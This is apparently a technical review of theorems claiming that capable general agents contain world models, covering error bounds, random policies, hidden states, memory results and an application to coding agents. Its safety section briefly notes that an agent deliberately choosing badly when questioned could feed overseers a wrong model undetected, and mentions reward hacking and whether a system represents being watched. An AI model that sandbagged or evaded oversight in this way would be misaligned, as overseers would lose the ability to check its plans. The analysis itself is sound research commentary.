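The first action only commits the robot to one of the alternatives. After each try, the robot has to return to a faulty machine, which may mean breaking the one it has just repaired. It can always do so, because every state is reachable from every other. The tries are independent, and the robot can't influence how many succeed, so its chances depend only on which alternative it picks.

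| k | Chance of at most k successes | Chance of more than k | Best first action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.03 | 0.97 | Tighten |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.85 | Tighten |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.62 | Tighten |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.35 | Oil |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.15 | Oil |

An optimal robot's choice flips at k = 3, so the observer estimates P as 3/10. Any probability between about 0.26 and 0.36 would have produced the same flip. With 100 tries, the flip comes at k = 30 and the range narrows to between 0.296 and 0.306. (The pseudocode that Richens and colleagues provide first subtracts half a success, which gives 0.25 for ten tries. The difference becomes negligible as the number of tries grows.)

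The robot's first action already reveals which alternative it prefers, so the observer doesn't have to watch any of the tries. By halving the range of k each time, the observer can find the flip in about four questions instead of asking about every k. Repeating this for every combination of state, action and next state gives the full set of transition probabilities.

An imperfect robot may flip at the wrong value of k, but its failure rate limits the error. At k = 2, a robot that chose "at most 2" would succeed 38% of the time instead of 62%, a regret of 0.38. Choosing "more than 3" at k = 3 would give a larger regret. A robot whose failure rate is below 0.38 must therefore flip at 3. With δ = 0.5, it could flip at 2, 3 or 4, so the estimate could be 0.2, 0.3 or 0.4.

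The general bound follows from the fact that the median, the value a random quantity is equally likely to fall above or below, is never more than one standard deviation from the average. A perfect agent flips at the median number of successes. An agent with failure rate δ flips at most one standard deviation divided by √(1 − δ) from the average. Dividing that distance by the number of tries gives a bound on the error in the estimate of P. Ten tries make a goal of depth 21, because each try consists of two sub-goals (reaching the faulty machine and oiling it, then getting the right result) and the first action adds one more.

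### Rare events

For a perfect agent with a depth of 51, which allows 25 tries, the bound is 0.10 when P is 0.5. When P is 0.01, the bound is 0.02, which is twice the probability itself, so an estimate of zero would fall well within it.

The method returns zero in this case. If an event has a 1% chance, there is a 78% chance that it never happens in 25 tries. The agent therefore prefers "at most 0 successes" from the start, just as it would if the event were impossible. The same is true of any probability below about 0.027. A perfect agent's answers for the 1% event would first differ from its answers for an impossible one at 69 tries, or a depth of 139.

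Richens and colleagues accept that an agent that is imperfect or handles only goals of limited depth may need to learn only a sparse model covering the more common transitions. Such an agent could still know about rare events, and a goal that set one unlikely event against another might reveal what it knew. But the theorem guarantees nothing about rare events, which matters to anyone who wants to use the recovered model to check for accidents.

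### Agents that pursue only immediate results

At n = 1, the formula divides by zero, so Theorem 1 gives no bound for an agent that pursues only immediate results. Theorem 2 shows that a better proof would not supply one. It concerns agents that are optimal for every goal of the form "make the next state one of these". Such an agent needs to know only which action gives the best chance of reaching one of those states, not what that chance is.

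Suppose the robot always oils a faulty machine when someone asks it to get the machine running in one step. That choice is optimal if oiling works 90% of the time and tightening a bolt 80%, and also if the figures are 2% and 1%. In their proof, Richens and colleagues consider environments in which all actions have identical effects. Every choice is then optimal whatever the probabilities are, so an observer can't rule out any value of P, however many one-step goals the agent achieves.

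This is compatible with the finding by Harwood and colleagues that an optimal policy for a single reward carries a definite number of bits about the environment. Theorem 2 concerns guaranteed limits on each probability, while their result is an average over possible environments. For example, if the chances of success for oiling and tightening are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, learning that oiling is better raises its expected chance from 1/2 to 2/3, although its actual chance could still be close to 0.

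### Recovering a model from imperfect agents

Real agents are unlikely to stay within a useful failure rate for every goal of a given depth, so Richens and colleagues tested whether their approach still works when an agent doesn't. They randomly generated an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, in which each action had at most five possible results in each state. They trained agents on records of between 500 and 10,000 random steps in this environment, using ten agents for each record length and a different record for each agent. Each agent built a model from its record and used it to plan. The researchers then tried to recover the transition probabilities from the agents' policies alone.

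They used a simpler method than the one in the proof, with weaker guarantees. For the faulty machine, the observer would ask the robot to choose between ten failures in a row and k successes in a row. Ten failures have a probability of 0.028, two successes 0.09 and three successes 0.027, so an optimal robot would choose successes at k = 2 and failures at k = 3. The observer then takes the midpoint, 2.5, and estimates the success probability as the value that would make "2.5 successes" exactly as likely as ten failures, which is 0.28.

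The average errors in the recovered probabilities fell both with the agents' experience and with the depth of the goals:

| Steps of experience | Depth 10 | Depth 50 | Depth 600 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

The agent had the maximum regret of 1 on some goals at every depth and with every amount of experience. This makes the bound in Theorem 1 infinite, but the average error was still low wherever the average regret was low.

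Goals of this type can turn a small mistake into an almost total failure. Suppose the true chance of success is 30% and the agent believes it is 35%. If it has to choose between 50 failures in a row and 20 successes in a row, it will choose the successes, which are actually about 500 times less likely. Its regret on this goal is 0.998, even though its belief is wrong by only 0.05.

This also limits the paper's claim that an agent with any failure rate below 1 must have an arbitrarily accurate model if it can handle deep enough goals. The claim is correct, but few agents are likely to meet its condition. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove that a suboptimal deterministic policy that depends only on the goal and the current state will exceed any given failure rate below 1 on some sufficiently deep goal.

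Most of the remaining error in the experiment probably came from the agents' own models. An agent with 10,000 steps of experience has seen each of the 100 combinations of state and action 100 times on average. If it estimates a probability of 0.2 from 100 observations, it will typically be off by about 0.03, close to the error at depth 600. Deeper goals hardly helped with the agents that had only 500 steps of experience, because their models contained little accurate information to recover.

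The designers had also programmed the agents to build and use explicit models. The experiment is therefore a good test of whether an observer can recover a model from behaviour, but it provides no evidence that an agent without a built-in model would acquire one. Only the theorem supports that claim here, and only for agents that meet its conditions.

### From a policy to a planner

Theorem 1 proves the information claim in a strong form. Someone who knows the policy and knows that it performs well enough can work out the environment's dynamics to within a known error. This goes beyond the description claim because the recovered probabilities are approximately true, not just beliefs that make sense of the agent's behaviour. Richens and colleagues contrast the theorem with representation theorems such as Leonard Savage's, which describe a consistent agent as maximising expected utility under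 some set of beliefs. An observer could ascribe beliefs and preferences even to an agent that acts completely at random, but that wouldn't show that the agent had learned anything.

A weak claim about storage also follows. Suppose one robot is competent in a workshop where oiling works 30% of the time, and another in a workshop where it works 60% of the time. When asked about ten tries with k = 4, the first should oil and the second should tighten, so their weights or code must differ somewhere. In this sense, the proceedings version is right to conclude that the world model "must be in there" in a sufficiently general agent.

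But the theorem doesn't restrict the form the information takes. Like the doctor with a long list of switching points, a robot could store its answers to the observer's questions as a list for each transition, such as "tighten, tighten, tighten, oil, oil". Anyone could then find the transition's probability by counting the entries before the first "oil". The robot would need an enormous table to do well at every goal up to a large depth, but nothing in the proof rules that out. Richens and colleagues state that they prove the policy contains a world model, not that the agent uses it for planning.

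The paper's claim that general agents "must have learned" a model also goes slightly beyond the theorem, which applies to a finished policy however it was produced, even if a programmer typed in the probabilities. An agent that starts out ignorant and learns during use may become very capable, but it can't be sure of choosing the right first action before it has seen anything, so the theorem doesn't cover it until it has learned enough to stay within the failure rate the theorem assumes. Richens and colleagues expect agents in complicated real environments to need some of this learning during use.

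We can replace the assumption that the agent performs well in the real environment with the assumption that its behaviour is nearly optimal according to its own world model. The same method then recovers the agent's own model, mistakes included, with the same bound on the error. This is closer to what an alignment researcher usually wants, and it could help to explain why an agent makes bad decisions. However, it can't prove that the agent has a model, because it assumes one.

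Interpretability researchers usually look for a model in a network's activations. The method of Richens and colleagues needs only the policy, so an outsider could apply it to a system whose weights are secret. But it can miss things that a search of the activations would find. If an agent knows a great deal about its environment but plans badly, the theorem does not guarantee that its choices reveal what it knows.

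Even a complete set of transition probabilities leaves out some knowledge of causes. If infection and fever appear in the same step, the probabilities don't determine which of them causes the other. An agent therefore needs less knowledge to pursue every goal in an unchanging clinic than to cope with arbitrary changes to the clinic, the ability Richens and Everitt had studied.

### Goals that ask for the answer

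The goals in the proof look less like ordinary tasks than like questions about probability. For example, one goal would have a maintenance robot oil a machine ten times, break it again after every success and end up with at most three successes, which is not a task anyone needs done. An agent that can reliably choose the better alternative for every k has in effect answered a series of questions about how often oiling works, so it is unsurprising that an observer can recover the frequency from its choices. Harwood and colleagues object that succeeding at these goals is equivalent to modelling the individual transition probabilities, and that this class of goals "feels unnatural". They prefer ordinary rewards, so their own theorem recovers much less.

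Richens and colleagues' paper contains a partial reply. The theorem is stated for all goals up to a given depth, but the proof uses only a small set of them, and the simpler method in the experiment uses a different set. Richens and colleagues think many other sets would work too, including tasks of other kinds. They conclude that an agent can't learn some simple tasks without acquiring enough knowledge, in principle, to generalise to any task.

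This shows that the agent doesn't have to be good at everything. But each transition probability needs its own small set of goals, and the experiment's environment has 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state. The goals for a single transition can also be complicated. With ten tries, there are 1,024 possible orders of success and failure, and the goal has to list all of them as alternatives. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) reduces this to two alternatives per goal.

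More importantly, both sets of goals in the 2025 paper still depend on how often a transition succeeds, so reducing the number of goals doesn't answer an objection to their type. Recovering the environment from agents that pursue ordinary goals would be a better answer. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents trained on a handful of rewards, though it uses the agents' internal estimates of future reward as well as their actions.

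The objection leaves the theorem intact but makes it harder to apply. A writer who cites it for a particular system has to show both that the system performs many long tasks and that a system with the wrong transition probabilities would do noticeably worse at them. If one repair method works 90% of the time and the alternative 10%, a robot can choose correctly between them for years even if it estimates those rates at 60% and 40%.

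### Proposed safety uses

Several proposals for safe AI require an accurate predictive model of an agent and its surroundings. Overseers would use it to check plans in advance, to let the agent explore without accidents, or to decide whether an action counts as deceptive or harmful. Richens and colleagues warn that agents may become capable in environments that people can't yet model, and suggest extracting the missing model from the agent itself. The theorem guarantees a more accurate model as the agent gets better at long tasks, which is also where they expect problems such as reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high score in ways its designers didn't intend. On their conference poster, they propose using the extracted model to verify the agent's plans and behaviour, and in their summary for non-specialists they add that it could help to debug agents in environments "we don't fully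 understand".

The idea is attractive because it doesn't depend on the use claim. If the overseer knows that a plan involves oiling the machine, and the recovered model gives oiling a 30% chance of success, they can calculate the plan's chance of success without a theory of how the agent chose it.

But the overseer has to know that the agent meets the failure rate on the relevant goals. Regret compares the agent's success with the best achievable, which depends on the transition probabilities the overseer is trying to find. The overseer could test the agent by running many trials, but could then also count how often oiling works without using the agent. The method saves effort only if there is some other reason to trust the agent's performance, such as a long record on similar tasks. If the agent deliberately chose badly when questioned, the assumption would fail, and the overseer would get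 a wrong model and couldn't use the theorem to detect the error.

The overseer also has to describe the goals in terms of the environment's states. This is easy for a machine that is either running or faulty. In an environment that people don't understand, the overseer may not know which states to ask about, and the method can't recover the probability of reaching a state that nobody has named. The recovered model may also treat rare accidents as impossible. Richens and colleagues leave methods that work on a larger scale to future work.

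In "General agents contain world models", Richens et al. also draw a conclusion about the limits of AI. If every sufficiently general agent has a policy that encodes an accurate model of its environment, training such an agent must be at least as hard as learning the model. If it isn't feasible to learn how an environment works, nobody can guarantee that an agent will succeed at long tasks in it. Their summary for non-specialists is "no capability without understanding". That is fair if "understanding" means information in the policy, but the word suggests more to most readers.

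The poster goes further with the slogan "No model-free path to AGI" (artificial general intelligence). In reinforcement learning, "model-free" usually describes training that doesn't build an explicit model of the environment. Theorem 1 leaves open whether such training could produce a general agent, but it implies that the policy of any agent so produced would encode a model anyway. The argument for building explicit models is therefore about convenience. Since the difficulty of learning the dynamics can't be avoided, a designer might as well have the result in a form that is easy to inspect and use.

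### The verdict on the 1970 theorem

Richens and colleagues describe the good regulator theorem as an influential attempt at a similar result. They summarise it as showing, under several strong assumptions, that an agent that minimises entropy must have a deterministic policy, which Conant and Ashby then interpret as a model. Richens and colleagues repeat the objection that this policy could be constant, and they don't regard its being deterministic as "meaningful evidence" of a model.

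The 2025 theorem excludes constant policies because the agent has to respond to its goal. A robot that always oiled first would commit itself to "at most 0 successes" when k = 0, and would then succeed 3% of the time when it could have succeeded 97% of the time. The hunter who always fires the wide shot has only one goal, so this test doesn't apply, but the same policy would do badly if a gamekeeper sometimes asked for a miss on the left. The theorem assumes determinism to simplify the proof, but its conclusion doesn't depend on that assumption.

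The July 2025 conference proceedings version is titled *General agents need world models*. The later version replaces "need" with "contain". It also replaces "are" with "contain" in the statement "general agents are world models", which is very close to Conant and Ashby's wording. The change is an improvement, since "need" suggests that the agent relies on a model to act, which is the use claim. "Contain" could still be misread as referring to a component that someone could find inside the agent, but the proof concerns only the agent's policy.

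## Allowing for randomness, hidden states and uneven competence

The theorem that Richens and colleagues proved in 2025 covers an agent that never acts randomly, always sees the full state of its environment and does reasonably well at every goal up to some depth. Few trained systems fit that description. Common training methods produce policies that act partly at random, a robot's camera shows only part of a room, and most systems do some tasks well and others badly. In 2026 several researchers dropped these conditions, usually one or two at a time. Each relaxation either gives a less accurate model or requires a new condition.

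### Agents that toss coins

Santiago Cifuentes extends the theorem to random policies in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*. The observer asks the same questions as before, such as whether the robot would rather aim for at most k successes in ten tries at oiling a faulty machine, or for more than k. A robot with a random policy may answer the same question differently each time, so the observer looks for the value of k at which the robot's more frequent answer changes.

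A robot with a failure rate of 0.2 has to favour the better alternative only when that alternative has more than a 62.5% chance of success. If oiling works 30% of the time, "more than 2" has a 62% chance, so at k = 2 the robot may favour either alternative. Tossing a coin there would give it a regret of only 0.19. A deterministic robot can't randomise, and picking the worse alternative would give it a regret of 0.38, so with the same failure rate it has to pick the better one.

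This table compares the largest possible errors in the observer's estimate when oiling works 30% of the time and each question involves 100 tries:

| Failure rate | Deterministic agent | Agent that may act randomly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| 0.4 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| 0.49 | 0.06 | 0.16 |
| 0.6 | 0.07 | No limit |

The method fails completely at a failure rate of 0.5. A robot could toss a fair coin for its first action and then pursue whichever alternative came up, so its choices would contain no information about oiling. It would still succeed half the time whatever k was, and since no robot can succeed more than 100% of the time, its regret would never exceed 0.5.

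Cifuentes compares this with testing whether a number is prime. The Miller–Rabin test uses random trials and fairly simple arithmetic, while the deterministic AKS algorithm relies on deeper algebra. On this view, randomness lets an agent get by with less understanding. The comparison is loose because the error bound measures what an observer can infer from the agent's choices, and a robot that knows exactly how often oiling works might still choose by tossing coins.

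### A robot that cannot see its machine

Hidden states can make randomness useful. Suppose a robot has to oil a machine and then tighten a bolt, but the machine looks the same at both stages. A robot with no memory and no randomness would repeat one action forever, but one that tossed a coin each time would eventually do both in the right order. Cifuentes therefore deals with random policies first and then proves that the same error bound holds when the agent can't see the full state.

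The result holds even if all states look alike. Suppose a robot has no sensors, so it can't tell a running machine from a faulty one. It has to choose between "at most k successes in ten tries" and "more than k". Its first action marks its choice, and after that it acts at random. There is no time limit, so it will eventually oil a faulty machine ten times. Each of those tries works with probability 0.3, even though the robot can't observe them. Its chance of meeting its goal therefore depends only on its first choice, and is the same as for a robot with sensors. If the robot chooses well for every k, an observer can recover the 0.3 from its choices.

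This robot's policy encodes how often oiling works, yet the robot never knows whether the machine is running and can achieve a goal without any sign that it has. Cifuentes finds this "somewhat counterintuitive" and offers three explanations. First, the goals hardly depend on the rest of the environment, so the agent only needs to work out which alternative is likelier. Second, the goals are about the true states. If they were about observations, such as seeing a green light, an agent for which everything looked the same could be optimal without knowing the transition probabilities. Cifuentes leaves open which probabilities an observer could recover in that case. Third, acting at random is optimal only because there is no penalty for delay, and adding one might make the theorem false.

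The blind robot also couldn't have learned the 30% figure from its own observations. Someone must have programmed it in, or trained the robot with rewards from a person who could see the machine.

### Repeating a history

A more natural aim under partial observability is to recover what the agent will observe next, rather than the hidden states behind it. Goyal and Yadav do this in *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*. (A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is the standard model of an environment with hidden states.) They prove that any agent that is optimal for a rich enough class of goals must implicitly encode a predictive model of its observations, provided that the environment can be restarted.

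Resets matter because the same observation can mean different things after different histories. To ask how often oiling starts a machine that has squeaked and then gone quiet, the observer needs goals in which that history occurs many times. Exact repeats can be rare. A history of 20 observations, each with a 50% chance, recurs about once in a million episodes. Goyal and Yadav show that the observer can instead accept any history that leaves nearly the same posterior over the hidden states. This adds a small, bounded error and exponentially reduces the number of samples needed.

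Their agent still has to be optimal, and the result applies only to environments that can be reset at will, which includes simulators but not hospitals or financial markets.

### Agents that are good at only some goals

The 2025 theorem assumes competence at every goal up to a given depth, and the number of such goals grows doubly exponentially with depth. Cifuentes requires competence only at goals with two alternatives, a run of successes or a run of failures. Richens and colleagues had used goals of this kind in their experiment. Suppose an optimal robot chooses to aim for 29 successes in a row over 100 failures in a row, but chooses 100 failures over 30 successes. Oiling must then work between 29.7% and 30.2% of the time. With n tries, the guaranteed error shrinks in proportion to (log n)/n, faster than the 1/√n of the original theorem.

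In return, the agent has to be deterministic again and precise about extremely unlikely events. If oiling works 30% of the time, each alternative in that example succeeds less than once in a quadrillion attempts. Nobody could check by trial whether a robot was good at such goals, and slightly wrong beliefs would again cause very high regret on some of them. An agent that meets this condition needs fewer abilities than the one in the 2025 theorem, but it may be no easier to find.

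Another approach is to ask for a model of only part of the environment. Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026), in *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*, prove that agents that can carry out a set of instructions in language must have a partial world model. This model covers affordances, the situations in which an action achieves its intended result. For example, a robot arm can pick up a block beside it but not one across the room. In the paper's experiments, a language model narrows a planner's search to useful actions and predicts their results, and the planner achieved higher rewards this way than with a full model. Since the designers put the partial model into the planner, the experiments support the claim that such a model is useful, but not that competent agents acquire one.

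An observer who doesn't know where an agent is competent faces a harder problem. Lu and colleagues prove that if an agent fails on some goals, one can construct a different environment in which the same policy would pass as competent. Suppose oiling works 30% of the time, and a robot with ten tries prefers "more than k successes" up to k = 3 and "at most k successes" from k = 4 onwards. Its choice at k = 3 is a mistake, but in a workshop where oiling worked 40% of the time, all its choices would be correct. An observer who sees only the policy can't tell whether the robot is competent in the second workshop or mistaken in the first.

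### Betting on future observations

Aran Nayebi's *What Capable Agents Must Know* allows for random policies and hidden states, and requires the agent to do well only on average. Nayebi replaces the long goals of the 2025 proof with bets on what the agent will observe.

A test consists of a sequence of actions and a set of possible observations. In one test, the robot oils the machine, presses the start button and hears a hum. Before the actions take place, the agent bets on whether the hum will follow. The bet has no effect on the environment, and the agent succeeds if the bet is right.

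The margin, m, is how far the probability of the result is from 50%. If a hum has a 75% chance, given everything the robot has observed so far, the margin is 0.25. The margin is also 0.25 if the hum has a 25% chance, though the better bet is then against a hum.

Let w be the probability that the agent makes the worse bet. The better bet succeeds with probability ½ + m and the worse one with probability ½ − m, so the agent's chance of success falls short of the best by 2mw. Dividing by the best chance gives the regret:

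regret = w × 4m / (1 + 2m).

With a margin of 0.25, the fraction is 2/3, so a robot that bets the wrong way 10% of the time has a regret of 0.067. With a margin of 0.01, the fraction is about 0.04, so even a robot that always bet the wrong way would have little regret.

This identity lets us use an agent's average regret to limit how often it bets wrong. Suppose the average is 0.02 and half the bets have a margin of at least 0.25. In the worst case, all the regret comes from that half, so the average regret there is at most 0.04. A wrong bet there has a regret of at least 2/3, so the agent bets wrong at most 0.04 ÷ 2/3 = 6% of the time on those bets. The result gives no limit for the other half.

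The limit is informative only if the evaluation includes both kinds of bet. If nearly every test ended in a hum, a robot that always bet on the hum would have very low regret without predicting anything. Nayebi therefore assumes that clear-cut bets in each direction make up some minimum share of the evaluation. This rules out the constant policies that make the 1970 theorem trivial.

When the agent sees its environment fully, averaging also gives a version of the 2025 theorem whose bound stays finite even if the agent fails completely on some goals. Nayebi uses the agent's average regret over the observer's questions to bound the average error in the recovered transition probabilities. With an average regret of 0.02 and 10,000 tries per question, the bound is about 0.05.

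However, this bound can never fall below the average regret, however many tries each question involves. Unlike in the 2025 theorem, greater depth can't make up for unreliability. A small average error can also include serious mistakes. If an environment has 2,000 transition probabilities, an average error of 0.02 could mean that 40 of them are completely wrong.

The recovered transition probabilities, even if they are perfect, cover the effects of actions but not what would have happened if the robot had acted differently. Nayebi shows this with a pair of models like the following two workshops, where oiling and tightening each start the machine half the time. In the first workshop, a hidden coin decides whether the machine will start, whatever the robot does. In the second, a hidden coin decides which action would work, with heads for only oiling and tails for only tightening. If the robot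 oils the machine and it starts, tightening would also have started it in the first workshop but not in the second.

### Even bets and the size of a probability

A bet for or against a result shows only whether the agent's choice fits a probability above or below 50%. Nayebi proves that this holds even when an observer knows the agent's best bet on every possible test.

Suppose a machine is sound with probability r and faulty otherwise, and looks the same in both cases until the robot acts. From then on, a sound machine shows a green light forever and a faulty one shows a red light forever, whatever the robot does. As long as r is above ½, the robot should bet on any result that includes the all-green sequence and against any that doesn't. It makes the same bets whether r is 0.6 or 0.9, so its bets don't reveal which, as with the gambler who could only take or refuse an even bet on rain.

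To estimate a probability, the observer lets the agent choose between the result and a lottery with a known chance of winning. Suppose there are ten lotteries, with chances of 5%, 15% and so on up to 95%, and the result has a 72% chance. A good agent prefers the result to the seven lotteries with chances up to 65% and prefers the other three to the result, so the observer estimates the probability as 7/10.

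If the agent's average regret on these choices is δ̄ and there are K lotteries, the average squared error of the estimates is at most

2δ̄ + 1/(4K²).

For a perfect agent and ten lotteries this is 0.0025, or a typical error of 0.05. But an average regret of 0.02 raises the typical error to as much as 0.21, and adding more lotteries brings it down only to 0.20. This is because a wrong choice loses little when the lottery's chance of winning is close to the true probability. An agent that treated an 80% chance as a certainty would choose wrongly only against lotteries with a chance above 80%, where it would lose little, and its average regret would be about 0.02. So an agent can have a good betting record even when its choices reflect poor estimates.

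The theorem also depends on what the agent is good at. The goals in the 2025 proof resembled questions about probability, and Nayebi's bets are questions about probability. Nayebi argues that adding a separate bet loses no generality, because any agent can commit internally to one of two incompatible plans before it acts. This shows that actions could express a prediction, but not that ordinary work requires one. A robot could be very good at repairs even if it is bad at betting on them. Anyone who applies the theorem to such a robot has to find decisions in its actual work that depend on the same predictions as the bets.

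### Histories that memory must keep apart

The bets also lead to a claim about memory. Suppose a robot hears a rattle from its machine. Oiling has a 75% chance of producing a hum if a squeak came before the rattle, and a 25% chance if a thump did. A robot that remembers only the rattle must bet the same way, or with the same random mixture, after both histories. Its probabilities of betting wrongly after the squeak and after the thump therefore add up to 1. Since a wrong bet has a regret of 2/3, the robot's regret averaged over the two histories is ½ × 2/3 = 1/3.

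Nayebi generalises this to a distribution of pairs of histories that end in the same observation. If the agent's average regret over the pairs is 0.02, then at most 6% of the evaluation can consist of cases where the two histories in a merged pair call for opposite bets on a test, each with a margin of at least 0.25.

Unlike Wentworth's two-stage theorem, this result doesn't require optimal decisions or the smallest possible memory. It also guarantees less. An agent may treat a 60% chance and a 90% chance alike, since the same bet is best in both cases. The result doesn't limit what else the agent stores.

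Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, prove a similar result for acting instead of betting. Their agent works in several versions of an environment without being told which one it is in. Suppose good behaviour in two versions leads through the same state but requires clearly different actions there. If an agent is nearly optimal in both versions, its memory at that state must differ between them.

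They tested the idea in a small maze, a corridor leading to a fork with a goal in either the upper or the lower arm. In half the cases, they swapped the up and down controls. An agent without memory reached the goal only 19% of the time, although picking an arm at random would have given 50%. Agents with various kinds of memory reached it between 75% and 88% of the time. When the agents with memory first arrived at the fork, a simple classifier could not detect from their internal states whether the controls were swapped. After they had tried an arm and come back, the classifier was right at least 97% of the time.

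The maze does not quite meet the theorem's conditions. No agent can know how the controls work when it first reaches the fork, so its memory there cannot differ between one set of controls and another. The theorem compares each agent with one that does know, so by its logic none of them is nearly optimal. The trained agents still reached the goal because a wrong turn adds only a few steps. The experiment is better evidence that agents store what they discover than that the theorem's conditions forced them to.

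Yamin and colleagues also point out that an agent can keep two versions apart without containing a model of them. At the fork, it would only need to remember "swapped" or "normal". To recover transition probabilities from memory, they also assume that the memory is sufficient to predict the value of every action for a range of one-step goals. This comes close to assuming the conclusion, because an action's value for a goal such as "be in that square next" is the probability that the action leads there.

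### Modules and matching memories

Nayebi derives several corollaries from the memory theorem by adding assumptions about the tests. The modularity corollary assumes that the tests fall into separate groups, such as one about motors and another about pumps. As the agent's regret approaches zero, its memory must keep the distinctions that matter for each group, which Nayebi calls "informational modularity".

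The proof applies the memory theorem to one group at a time, so the guarantee is weaker for rarer groups. With an average regret of 0.02 and margins of at least 0.25, the limit on harmful merging is 12% for a group that makes up half the tests. For a group that makes up 5%, the limit is above 100%, so it doesn't rule out any amount of merging. The corollary also doesn't require separate modules. A memory that mixed everything about motors and pumps would satisfy it, as long as no needed distinction was lost. This is much weaker than the modularity Wentworth hoped to derive.

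A related corollary covers tests from different regimes. If the same rattle calls for one confident bet in winter and the opposite bet in summer, a low-regret agent's memory must distinguish the seasons on those tests. Nayebi compares variables that track the regime to emotions, which influence many decisions at once, but doesn't claim that the agent feels anything. The proof shows only that memory differs whenever a bet flips, not that a single lasting variable tracks the regime across all tasks.

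The corollary on convergence states that two agents will have matching memories, up to a relabelling, under three conditions:

- Both agents' average regret approaches zero on the same tests.
- Each memory is minimal, so that it merges any two histories that call for the same confident bets on every test.
- The tests are complete. Whenever two histories differ in which confident bets they call for, some test that comes up with positive probability calls for opposite confident bets after them.

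The completeness condition is strict because a test separates two histories only if it calls for opposite bets after them. If a hum has an 80% chance after one history and a 50% chance after another, the hum test calls for a confident bet only after the first, so some other test has to separate them.

As in the two-stage theorem, the result depends heavily on the minimality condition. Without it, two networks with equally good records could each store different extra information. Nayebi relates the corollary to evidence that artificial networks and brains come to represent things in similar ways. But the corollary allows any one-to-one recoding, so it doesn't predict that the codes themselves will look alike.

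### From separate bets to a single model

*What Capable Agents Must Know* uses "world model" to mean any internal mechanism that is sufficient to determine or approximate the probabilities of the tests. Most people would use the term more narrowly, for one thing that an agent can use to answer many questions. Under the paper's definition, a robot with a separate rule for each test would qualify. One rule might take in the sounds so far and return a bet on the hum, while another returned a bet on the green light, and the two might have nothing in common. Low regret would show that each rule was good, but not that the robot had combined them into one model.

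Nayebi comes closest to recovering a single model in a theorem that adds several conditions. The theorem requires a short list of core tests whose probabilities determine those of all other tests. After each action and observation, a fixed linear rule must give the new probabilities from the old ones. The observer also needs as many suitably different histories as there are core tests. After each of these histories, the observer uses lotteries to estimate the probabilities of the core tests, both on their own and with one extra action and observation first. The observer can then solve simultaneous equations for the linear rule and use it to calculate predictions arbitrarily far ahead.

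The equations magnify errors, so the agent's regret has to be extremely low. Suppose there are ten core tests, five actions and twenty possible observations, and each of the ten histories makes a different core test certain and the rest impossible. The theorem's guarantee requires an average regret below about 0.00001 and more than 100 lotteries for each test. Nayebi expects the linear version to be practical only in restricted settings with resets and a limited set of workflows. For AI systems in open-ended use, Nayebi recommends estimating the tests one at a time.

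Even when the conditions hold, the observer assembles the model from the agent's many accurate choices, and the linear rule describes the agent's environment. The theorem therefore supports the claim that these choices contain enough information to build a single model. It doesn't establish whether one mechanism or thousands of separate rules produced the choices.

### Distinctions that no task tests

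All these conclusions depend on which tasks the evaluation includes. Nayebi writes that "no representation theorem can force an agent to distinguish" between internal states that its goals never test. If all of a repair robot's bets are about whether the motor will hum, it can have zero regret while ignoring whether the casing is hot, even if a hot casing means a fire is likely.

Adding a few tests about fire would not help much. Suppose one test in a thousand is about fire, and each such test calls for one bet after a history with a hot casing and the opposite bet after a history with a cold one, with a margin of 0.25. Never registering the heat would add only about 0.0003 to a robot's average regret, so an overseer who knew that this average was 0.001 could not conclude that the robot distinguished a hot casing from a cold one.

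The same applies to whether an AI system represents that someone is watching it. If none of its tasks depend on that fact, good performance gives no reason to expect the system to store it. Good performance doesn't rule this out either, because these theorems set only a minimum on what a competent agent must distinguish.

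## Testing a trained system

A theorem about regulators applies to a particular AI system only if the system meets the theorem's conditions. Someone who wants to know whether a system has a model has to check those conditions, and usually has to look inside the system as well. The work has six steps:

1. Name the variables. Decide what the system observes, which actions it can take, where it keeps information between actions, what counts as success, and which facts about the environment the model should cover.
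2. List the theorem's conditions and mark which of them hold.
3. Measure performance on the tests the theorem requires, which may differ from the benchmarks that developers publish.
4. Extract a model from the system's choices, value estimates or activations.
5. Compare the extracted model with the environment. Apply the same method to something that can't contain the model, such as an untrained network, to see how much the method itself contributes.
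6. Change the internal representation and see whether behaviour follows.

If a trained system meets the theorem's conditions and performs well enough, the theorem's conclusion follows without anyone examining the system's internals. Extraction can support a claim that a system carries or stores information, even if the system doesn't meet the conditions. Showing that the system uses the information requires an intervention, and even a successful intervention doesn't show whether the system predicts results before it acts.

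### The conditions for a coding agent

A coding agent is a language model that works on software by running commands, reading the output and editing files. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) describes the agent's environment as repositories, editors, sandboxes and terminals. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (Qwen Team, 2026) offers a natural choice of variables. An action is whatever the agent outputs in one turn, such as a shell command, and an observation is the output that comes back. The state is everything on the machine that could affect later output, including files the agent has never opened. The agent's memory is its weights and the text of the session so far.

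This table checks such an agent against the conditions of the 2025 theorem by Richens and colleagues:

| Condition | Does it hold? | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Finite environment | Yes, but uselessly | A disk has finitely many states, but far too many to list |
| Fixed transition probabilities | Only in a sealed sandbox | Package servers and colleagues' edits change what a command does |
| Every state reachable from every other | No | The agent can delete the only copy of a file |
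| Full state visible | No | The agent learns about the machine by querying it |
| Deterministic policy | Usually not | Language models normally choose their words partly at random |
| Limited failure rate on every goal up to some depth | Unknown, and unlikely | Benchmarks sample ordinary tasks, not all possible goals |

An investigator could fix some of these failures by sealing the sandbox, letting the agent restore a saved copy of the machine, and always taking the model's most likely word. Some files would still be hidden from the agent, and its competence would still be uneven. Cifuentes's extension, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, allows for hidden states and random choices, but it still requires an agent that chooses well between goals like "at most three successes in ten tries" and "more than three".

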